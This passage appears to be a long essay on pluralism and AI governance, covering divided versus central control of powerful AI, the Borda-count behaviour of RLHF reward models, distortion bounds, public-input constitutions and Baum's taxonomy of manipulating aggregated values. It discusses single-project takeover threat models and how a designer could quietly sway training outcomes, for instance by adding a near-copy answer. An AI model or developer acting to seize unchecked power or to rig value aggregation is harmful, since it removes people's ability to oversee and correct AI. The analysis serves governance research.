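Similar problems could affect AI policy. A developer facing strict rules in one country could train its next model in another, and developers who can choose their own certifiers may favor the most lenient. A country might also hesitate to regulate alone if it expected to lose the industry and still face the danger from AI built elsewhere. Common standards for certifiers would help, but the separate authorities would have to give up some independence.

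Institutions can learn from each other's experiments only if the results are comparable and everyone else can survive a failure. Ten school districts could adopt different rules for AI tutors, compare their pupils after a year and copy the best policy. This approach would not work for laboratories trying different ways of releasing a model that might help someone cause a pandemic, because one bad result would harm all the laboratories and everyone else. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* lists resilience as an advantage of polycentric systems, but a system is resilient only if the failure of one part does not spread to the rest.

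### Room for different ways of life

Groups may also want to live differently without treating their way of life as an experiment. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people are too different for any one community to be best for all of them. He proposed a framework in which people could found, join and leave communities but could not force outsiders to live by their rules. A community could abolish private property or require daily prayer if its members had chosen to belong.

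Chandran Kukathas takes a similar view in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), where he compares a free society to a group of islands under separate authorities. He argues that members must be free to leave their group, but he doesn't require the group to respect freedom or equality internally. He accepts that some groups will treat their members badly, but thinks that giving a central power the authority to reform them all is more dangerous.

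Some AI systems already serve particular communities. *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* (Lehrer, 2025) describes Magisterium AI, which gives guidance based on Catholic teaching, and Rebbe.io, which draws only on rabbinic sources. Rebbe.io will discuss Jewish dietary law in detail but won't recommend a kosher restaurant. Catholics and Jews can each use a system suited to their tradition without agreeing on what a single assistant should say about religion.

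This argument assumes that members have a real chance to leave and that a group's choices do little harm to outsiders. A child whose only AI tutor presents one religion as beyond question may never learn about the alternatives, and an adult who leaves the group may lose family and work. A group that governs itself may still depend on someone else's technology. If both religious assistants ran on a model that one company could alter or withdraw, that company would have power over both communities. If a group wanted to build something dangerous to everyone, some common authority would have to stop it.

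### Do conflicting goods call for plural institutions?

Nozick and Kukathas begin with differences between people, but the philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that good things conflict with each other. Under his value pluralism, liberty, equality, justice and mercy are all real goods, but people often have to give up some of one to get more of another, and no common scale can settle every such choice. Suppose a developer must decide whether its assistant should report a user who seems to have confessed to a violent crime. Reporting might save a life, but it would betray the user's confidence and might expose an innocent person to the police. Even if one person who cared about both safety and privacy made the decision alone, they would lose something of value either way.

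Berlin thought that some things are good and others evil whatever a society believes, and that people can reason about which choice suits a particular case, so he was not a relativist. He denied only that all goods fit into one ranking that every reasonable person must accept. Lehrer applies this to AI, arguing that societies should keep many models with different moral outlooks rather than impose one code of ethics on all of them.

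Philosophers dispute whether Berlin's claim supports plural institutions. William Galston argues in *Liberal Pluralism* (2002) that it does. If reasonable people can order genuine goods in different ways, a state that forces one ordering on everyone must justify doing so, and it cannot claim that its ordering is the only correct one. Galston therefore favours a presumption that people may live by their own values, and a limited state that shares authority with families, churches and other associations. George Crowder defends liberalism on different grounds in *Liberalism and Value Pluralism* (2002). He argues that anyone who takes the variety of goods seriously should want a society with room for many of them. He also argues that people who must choose between goods without a fixed ranking need to think for themselves, so he gives personal autonomy more weight than Galston does.

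John Gray accepts value pluralism but rejects the liberal conclusion. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he points out that personal liberty is only one good among many. If no ranking of goods holds everywhere, liberty cannot always come first, and some societies that restrict it may achieve goods that liberal societies lack. Robert Talisse objects to inferring liberalism from pluralism, because a theory about what values are like does not by itself imply how a state should act. When Galston says that coercion needs a special justification, he relies on a further moral principle in favour of liberty, which someone could accept or reject whatever they thought of Berlin's pluralism.

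Gray and Talisse are right that value pluralism does not require plural institutions. If safety and privacy have no fixed ranking, a central authority could choose safety and a group of independent bodies could choose privacy without either making a mistake. The case for divided power needs another premise, for example that everyone has an equal claim to choose which goods to pursue, or that people with unchecked power tend to abuse it.

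Value pluralism can answer the argument that a sufficiently wise ruler, perhaps an AI system, could work out the correct balance between all human goods and would then be entitled to impose it. If Berlin is right, no complete ranking of these goods exists, so a more intelligent ruler could predict consequences better but could not discover the correct balance.

Separate institutions can also draw attention to neglected goods. Lehrer notes that medical ethics requires a doctor to admit an error, while the doctor's lawyer may have a duty to advise silence. Both codes make sense because the two professions have different responsibilities. Similarly, a privacy commissioner and a safety regulator could each argue for the good they protect, so that whoever made the final decision would know what it sacrificed. But the assistant must either report the user or not, so someone still has to decide.

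### Truces and principled agreement

Gray hopes for a *modus vivendi*, a settlement that lets people with different values live together in peace. John Rawls used the same term in *Political Liberalism* (1993) for a truce he considered unstable, because he expected it to end once one side became strong enough to impose its will. His example was sixteenth-century Europe, where Catholics and Protestants each thought that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. When they tolerated each other, they did so only because neither side could win.

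He contrasted it with an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same political principles for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. One person might support religious freedom because she thinks forced faith has no value, and another because he thinks people should govern their own lives. Both would still support it if their side grew stronger, because their reasons don't depend on their side being weak.

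A truce depends on the balance of power. Suppose two AI projects share control of something worth 100 units, with 50 each. Either could try to seize the whole, but the attempt would use up resources worth 10 units whether it won or lost. With even odds, a project would expect to end up with 40 units, so it keeps the truce. If new technology raised its chance of winning to 70%, it would expect 60 units and would gain by attacking. Under an overlapping consensus, its leaders would think it wrong to seize control and would refuse even when they expected to gain from it.

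Madison relied partly on the motive behind a truce, expecting strong factions to accept a government that protected everyone because they could not be sure of staying strong. Leaders of an AI project who were confident of a permanent lead would not have that reason for restraint. How long a voluntary pause in AI development lasted would also depend on the motive behind it. A company that paused only because it expected its rivals to wait too would probably resume once it doubted them. If it paused because it thought the work wrong without better safeguards, it might hold out longer, though investors could still replace its leaders.

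Rawls thought that a truce could develop into agreement on principle as people came to value the institutions it made possible. He explained the growth of religious toleration this way, but that took generations, while the balance of power between AI companies can change in months. Agreement may be easier to reach if people's existing beliefs already support the same principle. A socialist who distrusts large firms, a libertarian who fears the state and a religious conservative who thinks no human being should have godlike power could all oppose giving one organisation control of the most powerful AI, even if they disagree about what the technology is for. But their consensus would restrain an organisation that rejected the principle only if they still had some means to stop it.

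### The danger of one dominant project

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes about the long-term future of AI, compares a single AI project that outpaced the world to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*. He thinks there would be something illegitimate about such a project taking power from everyone else, even if its leaders meant well and most people liked the result. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, which holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could change his mind. On this view, people have reason to object to one all-powerful project even if it carries out every value they hold.

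Cotton-Barratt also worries about how power would affect the people who held it. People ordinarily depend on others of roughly similar power, which puts pressure on them to behave well. The leaders of a dominant project would escape much of that pressure, and the project might attract people who wanted power for its own sake. He thinks that a coalition of countries would be better than one company or state, but that it would still need the support of their citizens, which would be hard to get if AI advanced quickly. His account is deliberately one-sided, and he accepts that decentralised development might make safety standards harder to maintain and that a single project might be the best available option.

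In *All Watched Over* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, extends the objection to an AI system that governs well. He responds to Amodei's tentative suggestion that AI systems might give people resources based on what the systems judge worth rewarding. Barak compares this to life under a parent or a benevolent dictator. In his view, no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, and a model's good character cannot replace democracy. He attributes the success of the United States to checks and balances, since its presidents have not all been saints or geniuses.

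In 1788, Madison considered whether a hereditary or self-appointed ruler, independent of the majority, could protect minorities. He objected that such a ruler might as easily side with the majority or turn against both. An independent AI ruler would raise the same problem unless people could verify its values and correct it later, and the power to correct it would itself be a check on its power.

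Barak doesn't deny that AI is dangerous, but points out that governments have often used real threats to justify taking away freedoms, as when real Soviet spies were used to excuse McCarthyism. He also doubts that a centralised project would lead to a decentralised future, because revolutions that concentrate power often end in authoritarian rule. But the technology favours concentration, since more capable systems have required more computing power, data and electricity, which few organisations can afford. Barak thinks institutions and legislators can still choose a different path, but he does not say which institutions should have which powers.

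### Several projects, several overseers

One way to divide power would be to have several AI projects that each answer to a different body, such as the American Congress, a European institution or an international assembly. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that multiple projects would reduce the risk that one set of values becomes permanent, and would allow more outsiders to look for flaws. They might also make war less likely, since a country that expected a rival to gain permanent control through AI might attack first. The essay acknowledges that several projects could spread dangerous capabilities and find it harder to cooperate, so central control may do better on those points.

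Separate overseers would restrain the projects only if they had some power over one another. If each could approve its own project alone, there would be three independent chances of a reckless decision. They could instead agree to require approval from two of the three for any training run above a certain size, and to let inspectors from each project visit the others. The overseers would also need different interests. If all of them cared most about staying ahead in a race, they might approve one another's projects as a favour.

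Lehrer values diversity in the models themselves. If every AI system had the same design and moral rules, one flaw could spread through billions of copies, whereas different designs would limit its spread. He recommends separate training environments, technical systems and oversight bodies. But models from different companies may still share weaknesses if they learn from much the same text and their developers copy one another's methods. Even real diversity contains only the failures that need many systems to go wrong at once, so it offers little protection against a single model that can do catastrophic harm on its own.

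Glen Weyl, who helped develop quadratic voting, wants institutions to take account of how people's opinions are connected. *Why I Am a Pluralist* (Weyl, 2022) rejects both a society of isolated individuals and one in which a single collective, such as the nation state, takes precedence. Weyl would let groups run their own affairs and keep the rules between groups neutral. He also thinks a proposal deserves more weight if its supporters come from very different groups. Suppose 60 of 100 delegates support a limit on training new models. If all 60 belong to one party, they may share a mistake or an interest. If 20 come from each of three parties that rarely agree, a shared mistake is less likely.

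Weyl uses the same idea to modify quadratic voting, in which friends can gain influence by spreading their credits among themselves. Under his version, votes from closely connected people would reinforce one another less, but votes from people with few connections would keep their full effect. He also cites Lionel Penrose's 1946 proposal that a delegation's voting power should grow with the square root of the population it represents. In an international AI body, a country of 400 million people would then have twice the votes of one with 100 million, instead of four times.

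Weyl's argument about error, like Condorcet's jury theorem, applies to questions of fact, such as whether a model is safe. On questions of values, Madison's concern about majorities gives Weyl a separate reason to value broad support, because support from three parties makes it less likely that one faction is using its majority to dominate the others.

Someone must still decide which groups count and how closely their members are connected. Weyl admits that technical experts could design rules that looked neutral but favoured their own interests, and that many people might find the rules too complicated to accept as legitimate. Calculating the weights might also require intrusive information about people's relationships, though he thinks designers could limit this. People might hide their ties to gain more influence, but he expects many to keep them because belonging to a group has its own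 benefits. He suggests trying the rules first in cities, companies and other organisations, where a failed design would do limited harm. An AI company could test them on a question such as how its assistant discusses religion, well before anyone used them to decide whether to train a more dangerous model.

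## The case for combining many people's values inside one AI system

An assistant that discusses religion with hundreds of millions of people has to deal with their disagreements in every reply, and no assembly or court could review every reply. Supporters of this view argue that if a few AI systems are going to advise most people, or act for them, training should combine people's values fairly. The model could then weigh competing claims case by case, in situations no legislature foresaw.

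A company that consulted nobody would still build values into its AI system, because it would have to reward some answers over others. Conitzer and colleagues note that developers have often recruited the people who compare answers through crowdwork sites such as Mechanical Turk. They expect that choosing the participants and voting rule deliberately would be fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect it to produce more accurate answers to factual questions, because a varied group is less likely to miss something important.

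### How feedback training works

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. It gives each answer *y* a number *r*(*y*), and most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, in which the chance that a person prefers answer *y* to answer *z* is

σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*t*</sup>).

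Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen, but if one answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%. Developers pick the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

In the last step, the developers adjust the model to produce answers with higher rewards, while penalizing it for moving far from the original model. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer *y* is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e<sup>*s r*(*y*)</sup>, where *r*(*y*) is the answer's reward and *s* measures how strongly the developers favor higher rewards.

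The formula treats disagreement as random error around a shared opinion. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as the utility of a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's choices. Those preferences may not match any real person's.

### Why the reward follows the Borda count

When people really do disagree, the fitted rewards amount to a voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the proof. Suppose developers have unlimited comparisons among a fixed list of answers, compare every pair equally often and may give each answer any reward. Let *p* be the share of people who prefer *y* to *z*, and let *d* = *r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*). The misfit between the model's predictions and people's choices on this pair is

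−*p* log σ(*d*) − (1 − *p*) log(1 − σ(*d*)).

If *d* rises slightly, the misfit changes at the rate σ(*d*) − *p*, which is the predicted share minus the true one. At the best fit, a small change in *r*(*y*) cannot reduce the total misfit, so these differences must add up to zero over all the other answers *z*:

Σ σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) = Σ *p*(*y*, *z*).

The right-hand side is the average number of answers that people rank below *y*. This is *y*'s Borda score divided by the number of people, because the Borda count gives an option one point each time a person ranks another option below it.

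Adding ½ to both sides, as if *y* also competed against itself and tied, turns the left-hand side into *f*(*r*(*y*)), where *f*(*t*) = Σ σ(*t* − *r*(*z*)) and the sum covers every answer on the list. Because *f* is the same for all answers and always increases with *t*, one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. This may suit an assistant that serves everyone, although critics complain that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

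### How a near-copy can change the winner

Suppose a model can give either of two answers, P and N, to a moral question. Of 100 people, 51 prefer P and 49 prefer N. P wins, with a lead in reward of only 0.04. The developers then add Q, a slightly worse near-copy of N:

| Answer | Rank given by 51 people | Rank given by 49 people | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | first | third | 102 |
| N | second | first | 149 |
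| Q | third | second | 49 |

N now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about P and N. N gains 100 points because everyone ranks it above Q, while P gains only 51 points, from the people who rank it above Q.

If P's reward is set at 0, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.71 for N and −0.80 for Q. The reward model then predicts that 67% of people prefer N to P, when 49% do, and that 82% prefer N to Q, when everyone does. Both predictions are wrong, although they add up to 149%, as the true figures do.

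The last step of training can turn this error into a large change in behaviour. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give each answer and the developers push with *s* = 10. Adding Q then changes the trained model from one that gives P about 60% of the time to one that gives N more than 99% of the time.

Processing the data differently could reverse the result again. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers keep only the majority's judgement on each pair of answers before they fit the rewards. The reward model then ranks answers by how many pairs they win, and P wins both of its pairs.

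### What the research proves about near-copies

Language models often express one idea in many wordings, so near-copies are common in training data. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) defines a method as robust if adding an answer very similar to an existing one hardly changes the rewards, and proves that the standard method fails this test. Its remedy gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, so ten answers that say nearly the same thing together count for about as much as one distinctive answer.

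The guarantee requires people's choices to change smoothly as answers change, so people should split almost evenly between two nearly identical answers. The example fails this condition because everyone prefers N to Q. N overtakes P once more than 53% of people prefer N to Q, and the new weights would not restore P's win when everyone does. The remedy mainly prevents the number of copies from deciding the result, as when twenty versions of a weak answer raise the score of whichever rival beats it most often. Someone must also decide how to measure similarity. Two answers about abortion that differ by one word might get a high computed similarity score but seem opposite to a reader.

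Another problem is that real reward models can't give each answer an independent reward. They calculate rewards from features that many answers share, so a change that improves the fit for one pair of answers may worsen it for another. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that some reward models of this kind will score answer A below answer B even though everyone prefers A, a mistake that any standard voting rule would avoid in an ordinary election.

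### How much welfare comparisons can lose

P's majority does not show that P is better for people on average. The 51 might value P at 1 and N at 0.9, while the 49 value P at 0 and N at 1. N is then worth 0.95 on average and P 0.51, so the near-copy has led the developers to the better answer. But the rankings of P and N would be the same if the 51 valued N at 0 and the 49 valued it at only 0.1, in which case N would be worth 0.05 on average and P still 0.51.

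Gölz and colleagues call the resulting loss "distortion". They divide the highest average utility any model could achieve by the average utility of the trained model, and look for the population in which this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means people might get only half the benefit they could have had.

They assume that each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, using that person's own utilities. Someone who values *y* at *u*(*y*) and *z* at *u*(*z*), on a scale from 0 to 1, prefers *y* with probability σ(*β*(*u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*))). The number *β* measures how reliably people choose what they value more. If each person makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

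(*β* / 2) × (1 + e<sup>−*β*</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−*β*</sup>).

| *β* | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion a method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

The loss grows as people become more reliable, because their mistakes help us tell how strongly they feel. People who sometimes make mistakes make fewer of them on matters they care about, so we can infer the strength of their preferences from their errors, which we can't do for someone who always picks the better answer.

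Even when people make errors in choosing, different populations can produce the same data. Take *β* = 5, and suppose two thirds of people value *y* at 0.22 more than *z*, while one third value *z* at 1 more than *y*. The larger group chooses *y* about 75% of the time and the smaller group almost never does, so each answer wins about half of all comparisons. The result would be the same if nobody cared which answer they got, but in this population *z* provides about 0.19 more utility on average. Better data could help distinguish these populations. Halpern and colleagues report that asking each person for two comparisons can, under certain conditions, reveal how preferences are distributed, and that the time people take to choose also provides information about how strongly they feel.

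The standard method's distortion is higher than the unavoidable minimum. Gölz and colleagues show that it can reach about *β* even with no limit on how far the model may move from the original. When the model has to stay close to the original, as in practice, distortion can grow exponentially with *β*. These are worst cases across all possible populations, not estimates for any existing assistant. The results also assume that one person's utility can be compared with another's, which Arrow denied.

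### Training without a single reward

In Nash learning from human feedback, developers look for the model whose answers do best in comparisons against the strongest possible rival, without giving each answer a reward. They can get close to this goal by training a model against versions of itself. In the example, the resulting model always gives P, because 51% of people prefer P to N and 51% prefer P to Q. If majorities form a cycle, the model picks its answers using the lottery based on the sizes of the majorities.

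Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the lowest possible distortion, whatever the original model and however far the new one is allowed to move from it. If the aim is high average utility, this is a strong argument for the method over standard training. Exact duplicates of an answer do not affect the method's result, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies still can. Average utility can also be high while a minority is served badly.

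### Collective Constitutional AI

Comparisons show which answer people prefer but not the principle behind their choice. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, starts from written principles instead. An AI system uses them to criticise and revise the model's answers, and then to judge pairs of answers in place of human workers. People still have to write the constitution and settle their disagreements about what it should say.

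*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's 2023 consultation of about 1,000 Americans. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers kept the statements that both groups supported, merged duplicates and rewrote the results as instructions for a model.

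About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written, but the public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Researchers trained one model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well in language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in tests covering nine social categories, such as age and disability.

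The experiment showed that a company could use public input without making its model noticeably less capable. It is less informative about how to settle conflicts of values, because it left out many of the statements on which people disagreed. For example, the two groups split over whether an AI system should put the common good before individual rights. A model trained on the agreed principles must still respond when a user asks about compulsory vaccination, and its answer will depend on its other training or on how it interprets vague principles.

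The companies continued to seek public input, but they set the terms. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the model's constitution. Its own staff led the writing of the much longer constitution it published in January 2026. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025 it compared its rules for model behaviour with the views of more than 1,000 people. It changed some passages in response and decided which other suggestions to leave out.

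### Aggregating values instead of clicks

People's choices may be poor evidence of their values. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that a person who puts work before family out of ambition makes the same choices as one who does so under pressure from others. A company that counts clicks may mistake compulsive scrolling for a desire for friendship. Preference rankings also leave out people's reasons. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, their rankings cannot show that both care about democratic debate but disagree about what threatens it.

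Written principles can include reasons, but a model must still infer what words like "harmful" mean in a new case. Edelman and colleagues would give AI systems more structured descriptions of people's values that record how the values fit together and when they apply. They acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Someone would also have to decide which desires count as values, and people may disagree about that too.

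In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed another approach, the moral parliament, drawing on work with Toby Ord. He meant it for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true, and the delegates bargain and vote. The parliament could also combine many people's values if each moral outlook got seats in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

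Suppose 60 delegates mildly want an assistant to explain the law on assisted dying, and the other 40 strongly want it not to. The 60 also strongly want the assistant to refuse to write gambling advertisements, which the 40 mildly want to allow. Each side values its strong wish at 10 and its mild wish at 1. Under majority voting, the 60 would win both votes and score 11, so they have no reason to compromise. Bostrom therefore asks delegates to bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, even though the most popular option will win. The 60 then expect 6.6 without a deal, and the 40 expect 4.4. If each side gives way on its mild wish, both get 10.

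This rule lets minorities protect what matters most to them without anyone having to compare how strongly different groups feel. But it works only if delegates ignore how the vote will really be decided. Designers could make software delegates do this, but human politicians probably would not.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) tests a simpler arrangement without bargaining. A language model proposes several answers, and a jury of small reward models, each fitted to one person's choices, ranks them and votes. Freedman simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, with values specified by hand. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules picked the same answer in seven of nine cases. When the juries were mixed, the rules agreed in only one of three cases. On a question about marriage, the mixed jury usually chose the sixteenth-century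 jury's favourite under plurality voting and instant runoff, but the twentieth-century jury's favourite under the Borda count. The choice of rule may therefore matter most where people differ most, although this was a small test with simulated jurors.

Freedman's design also allows for changes in values. Developers can add new jurors and remove old ones without retraining the whole system. If the jury includes equal numbers from each of the last five years, and society's values move by at most one unit a year, the mixture is at most two units out of date on average. A longer period would provide more jurors but keep older opinions in the vote. These updates would help prevent lock-in, as long as whoever runs the system keeps making them.

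### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that an advanced AI system should predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had developed further together. The system would act where these predicted wishes agreed. He illustrated the idea with a man who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. An assistant that knew he wanted the diamond would give him box B.

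Yudkowsky did not want the programmers' values, or those of any single era, to govern the future permanently. He also thought that pushing humanity in a narrow direction should require more agreement than preventing such a push.

The proposal works best for disagreements that rest on mistakes. If people oppose a medicine only because they think it is unsafe, better information could change their minds. But disagreements about values remain even after people agree on the facts. Further reflection might reduce them, or it might make each side's position more consistent and more firmly opposed to the other's. If Berlin was right that genuine goods have no single correct ranking, people could reflect perfectly and still reach different conclusions, leaving the system with little to act on.

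The predictions would also depend on the designers' choices about what counts as knowing more, which experiences improve a person's judgement and in what order the imagined people encounter the arguments. People today could not easily check the result, because a system might recommend something almost everyone now rejects whether it had predicted correctly or malfunctioned. Yudkowsky later wrote that he did not intend the proposal for anyone's first attempt at advanced AI. It has some appeal as an account of the ideal, but it gives today's developers no procedure they can carry out.

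### One compromise model or many models

A single model can give everyone an answer that few people wanted. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) imagine two equally large groups and two answers. Each group values its favourite answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any model that treats everyone alike, including one that chooses at random, provides an average utility of ½, while a model that knows each user's group can provide 1.

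People belong to many groups, so training a separate model for every combination would spread the data too thinly. Brodkey and colleagues devised a method for training one model to adapt its answers and serve all the chosen groups well at the same time. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, letting it learn from only one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the best single choice of coffees was on average 8% better than what the method provided, and 28% better than what Nash learning, which treated everyone alike, provided.

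Coffee is an ideal case for this approach because one person's cup does not affect anyone else's. The method measures only how much each group likes the answers its own members receive, so it does not address the harm to outsiders that worries Korinek and Balwit. It also has no benefit if knowing which group people belong to does little to predict what they want.

Personalising a model to one person could also reinforce that person's existing opinions and narrow what they read, a concern Halpern and colleagues cite. One alternative is to show users answers from several models with different outlooks, which would let them see that others disagree. But this would not help when an AI agent must either make a payment or refuse.

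When an AI system acts over many steps, people may care about its actions as a whole. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) shows how to apply methods such as approval voting and the Borda count to complete plans of action. People would still need a method like these to choose a single plan that affects everyone, no matter how many personal AI assistants they had.

### Manipulating whose values count

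Someone who wants to control a system that follows society's values can try to change which values it finds. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, sorts the possibilities by what a manipulator changes and when. Some take place while people design the system, and others once it is in use:

| What changes | While people design the system | Once the system is in use |
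|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Count only allies | Kill rivals |
| How the system measures values | Ask loaded questions | Force rivals to assimilate |
| How the system combines values | Draw groups to favour one side | (none listed) |

In Baum's most extreme case, one country builds an advanced AI system that will follow the values of everyone alive, and a second country kills the first country's population so that the system will follow the second country's values. Less violent ways to influence the system include intimidation, disinformation and paying for a large advertising campaign. If AI systems gained a vote, a company could make millions of copies of one that agreed with it. Baum also argues that genocide left fewer Indigenous people to be counted, so a system that weighs all living people equally would carry that bias forward.

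The example of P, N and Q suggests that a designer who wanted N to win could influence the result less noticeably by adding Q to the list of answers. The designer wouldn't have to exclude a voter, ask a loaded question or change the voting rule, so the list of answers deserves as much scrutiny as the list of participants.

Some voting rules can reduce the reward for dishonesty. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows that, under its assumptions about utilities, nobody gains by misreporting if a system decides each choice between two actions by a separate vote. Exaggerating has no effect because only which action a person prefers counts. But this rule doesn't account for how strongly people feel, and it doesn't stop designers from choosing biased questions or excluding people.

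Baum does not regard every attempt to change people's values as wrong, since education and honest argument also change them. Separating good influence from bad requires a standard independent of the combined values, because anything that influenced those values would also affect a standard drawn from them. Baum suggests that designers could base a system on another ethical theory, such as increasing happiness, or let public values guide it only within limits set by such a theory. Either approach would make manipulation less rewarding, but people also disagree about ethical theories, and someone would have to choose one.

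Supporters of aggregation can reply that elections face many of the same threats, and that democracies respond with secret ballots, independent officials and courts rather than abandoning voting. The comparison is fair, but those safeguards are institutions outside the vote, and a training method has no equivalent unless someone builds one.

### When companies ignore the public

Companies that consult the public remain free to disregard the answers. Baum warns that designers could also use a biased process as cover, as authoritarian governments use sham elections. He expects systems designed to maximise shareholder value to have extensive biases. Anthropic adopted a single principle from its experiment, which shows that the participants had no power to insist on the rest. This doesn't prove bad faith, since about half of the public's constitution already matched Anthropic's own.

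One reply is that publishing people's input lets outsiders see when a company ignores it. If the company releases the votes, the rule for combining them and its reasons for rejecting a principle, journalists and customers can compare the model with what people asked for. Freedman's jury would make this easier, because outsiders could trace how each juror's ranking affected the answer, which they can't do from an ordinary reward model's single score. But the company could still choose the jurors, decide which answers they saw or switch the jury off.

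Another reply is that some influence is better than none. If a company is going to train an assistant for millions of people anyway, public input may remove a bias that its staff overlooked, as the results of Collective Constitutional AI suggest. This is a good reason to ask the public, but it doesn't justify letting the company alone decide how to use the answers.

Governments could make advice binding, either by law or by buying only models that follow publicly chosen principles, as Frazier's citizens' council would require. They would then need to know whether a company had trained its model by the agreed method, which may be impossible to tell from the model's answers alone. Inspectors would need access to the training data and records, and someone would need the power to stop a release if the company had broken the rules.

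## The case for central control

A sufficiently dangerous AI model built in one country would also threaten others, whose inspectors have no power to stop its release. Advocates of central control therefore want one authority to have the final say over the most powerful AI. They can defend this without claiming that the authority would know the right values, by arguing that people can keep debating values only if nobody is able to cause a catastrophe that would make debate impossible.

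### Harm that a single actor can do

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this argument its best-known form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are technologies that mostly do good, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, because they require scarce materials and large factories. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Very few people want to destroy a city, but they would have been enough to make the technology a black ball.

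Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what almost everyone opposes, the world has no dependable way to solve global cooperation problems, and people act from a wide range of motives. Bostrom discusses four ways to become safer: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much more effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He thinks the last two would offer the most general protection but warns that they could also help a tyrant.

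The number of actors matters because the risks add up. Suppose each actor with a certain kind of model has a 1% chance per year of causing an irreversible catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* actors does so is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>:

| Actors | Each has a 1% chance per year | Each has a 0.1% chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
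| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |

According to one argument, disagreement about values is a reason for central control. The more varied the actors' values, the more likely it is that one of them wants to cause harm or thinks the risk is worth taking, and the most reckless actor decides for everyone (the "unilateralist's curse"). Having a tenth as many actors helps at least as much as making every actor ten times more careful.

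A single authority would have to meet two conditions to reduce the danger. In the example, if it replaced ten actors, its own yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, including by abusing its power, would have to be below 9.6%. It would also have to be able to detect and stop those ten, or it would be an eleventh actor. The argument therefore supports an authority with power over everyone who could build such a model, and a national project would not have that power.

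Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent threats to its supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an AI system or a set of norms that everyone enforces. The definition doesn't specify how the agency makes decisions. For example, a world assembly could vote on whether to ban, license or freely allow the most capable models, and let each country choose how its AI assistants discuss religion. The assembly might still face a majority cycle, and outvoted countries could not leave. Bostrom thinks a singleton could prevent arms races, but a bad one would be unusually hard to remove.

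### One Western project or several

Some plans would start with a smaller step, merging the leading Western companies' work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares a single project with several on racing, the concentration of power, and the security of the models' weights (their trained parameters).

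A single project would have no Western competitors, so it would have less reason to neglect safety in order to finish first. The gain might be small, because teams inside the project could still compete and governments could regulate several projects to slow a race between them. Competition also gives companies reason to look for flaws in one another's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

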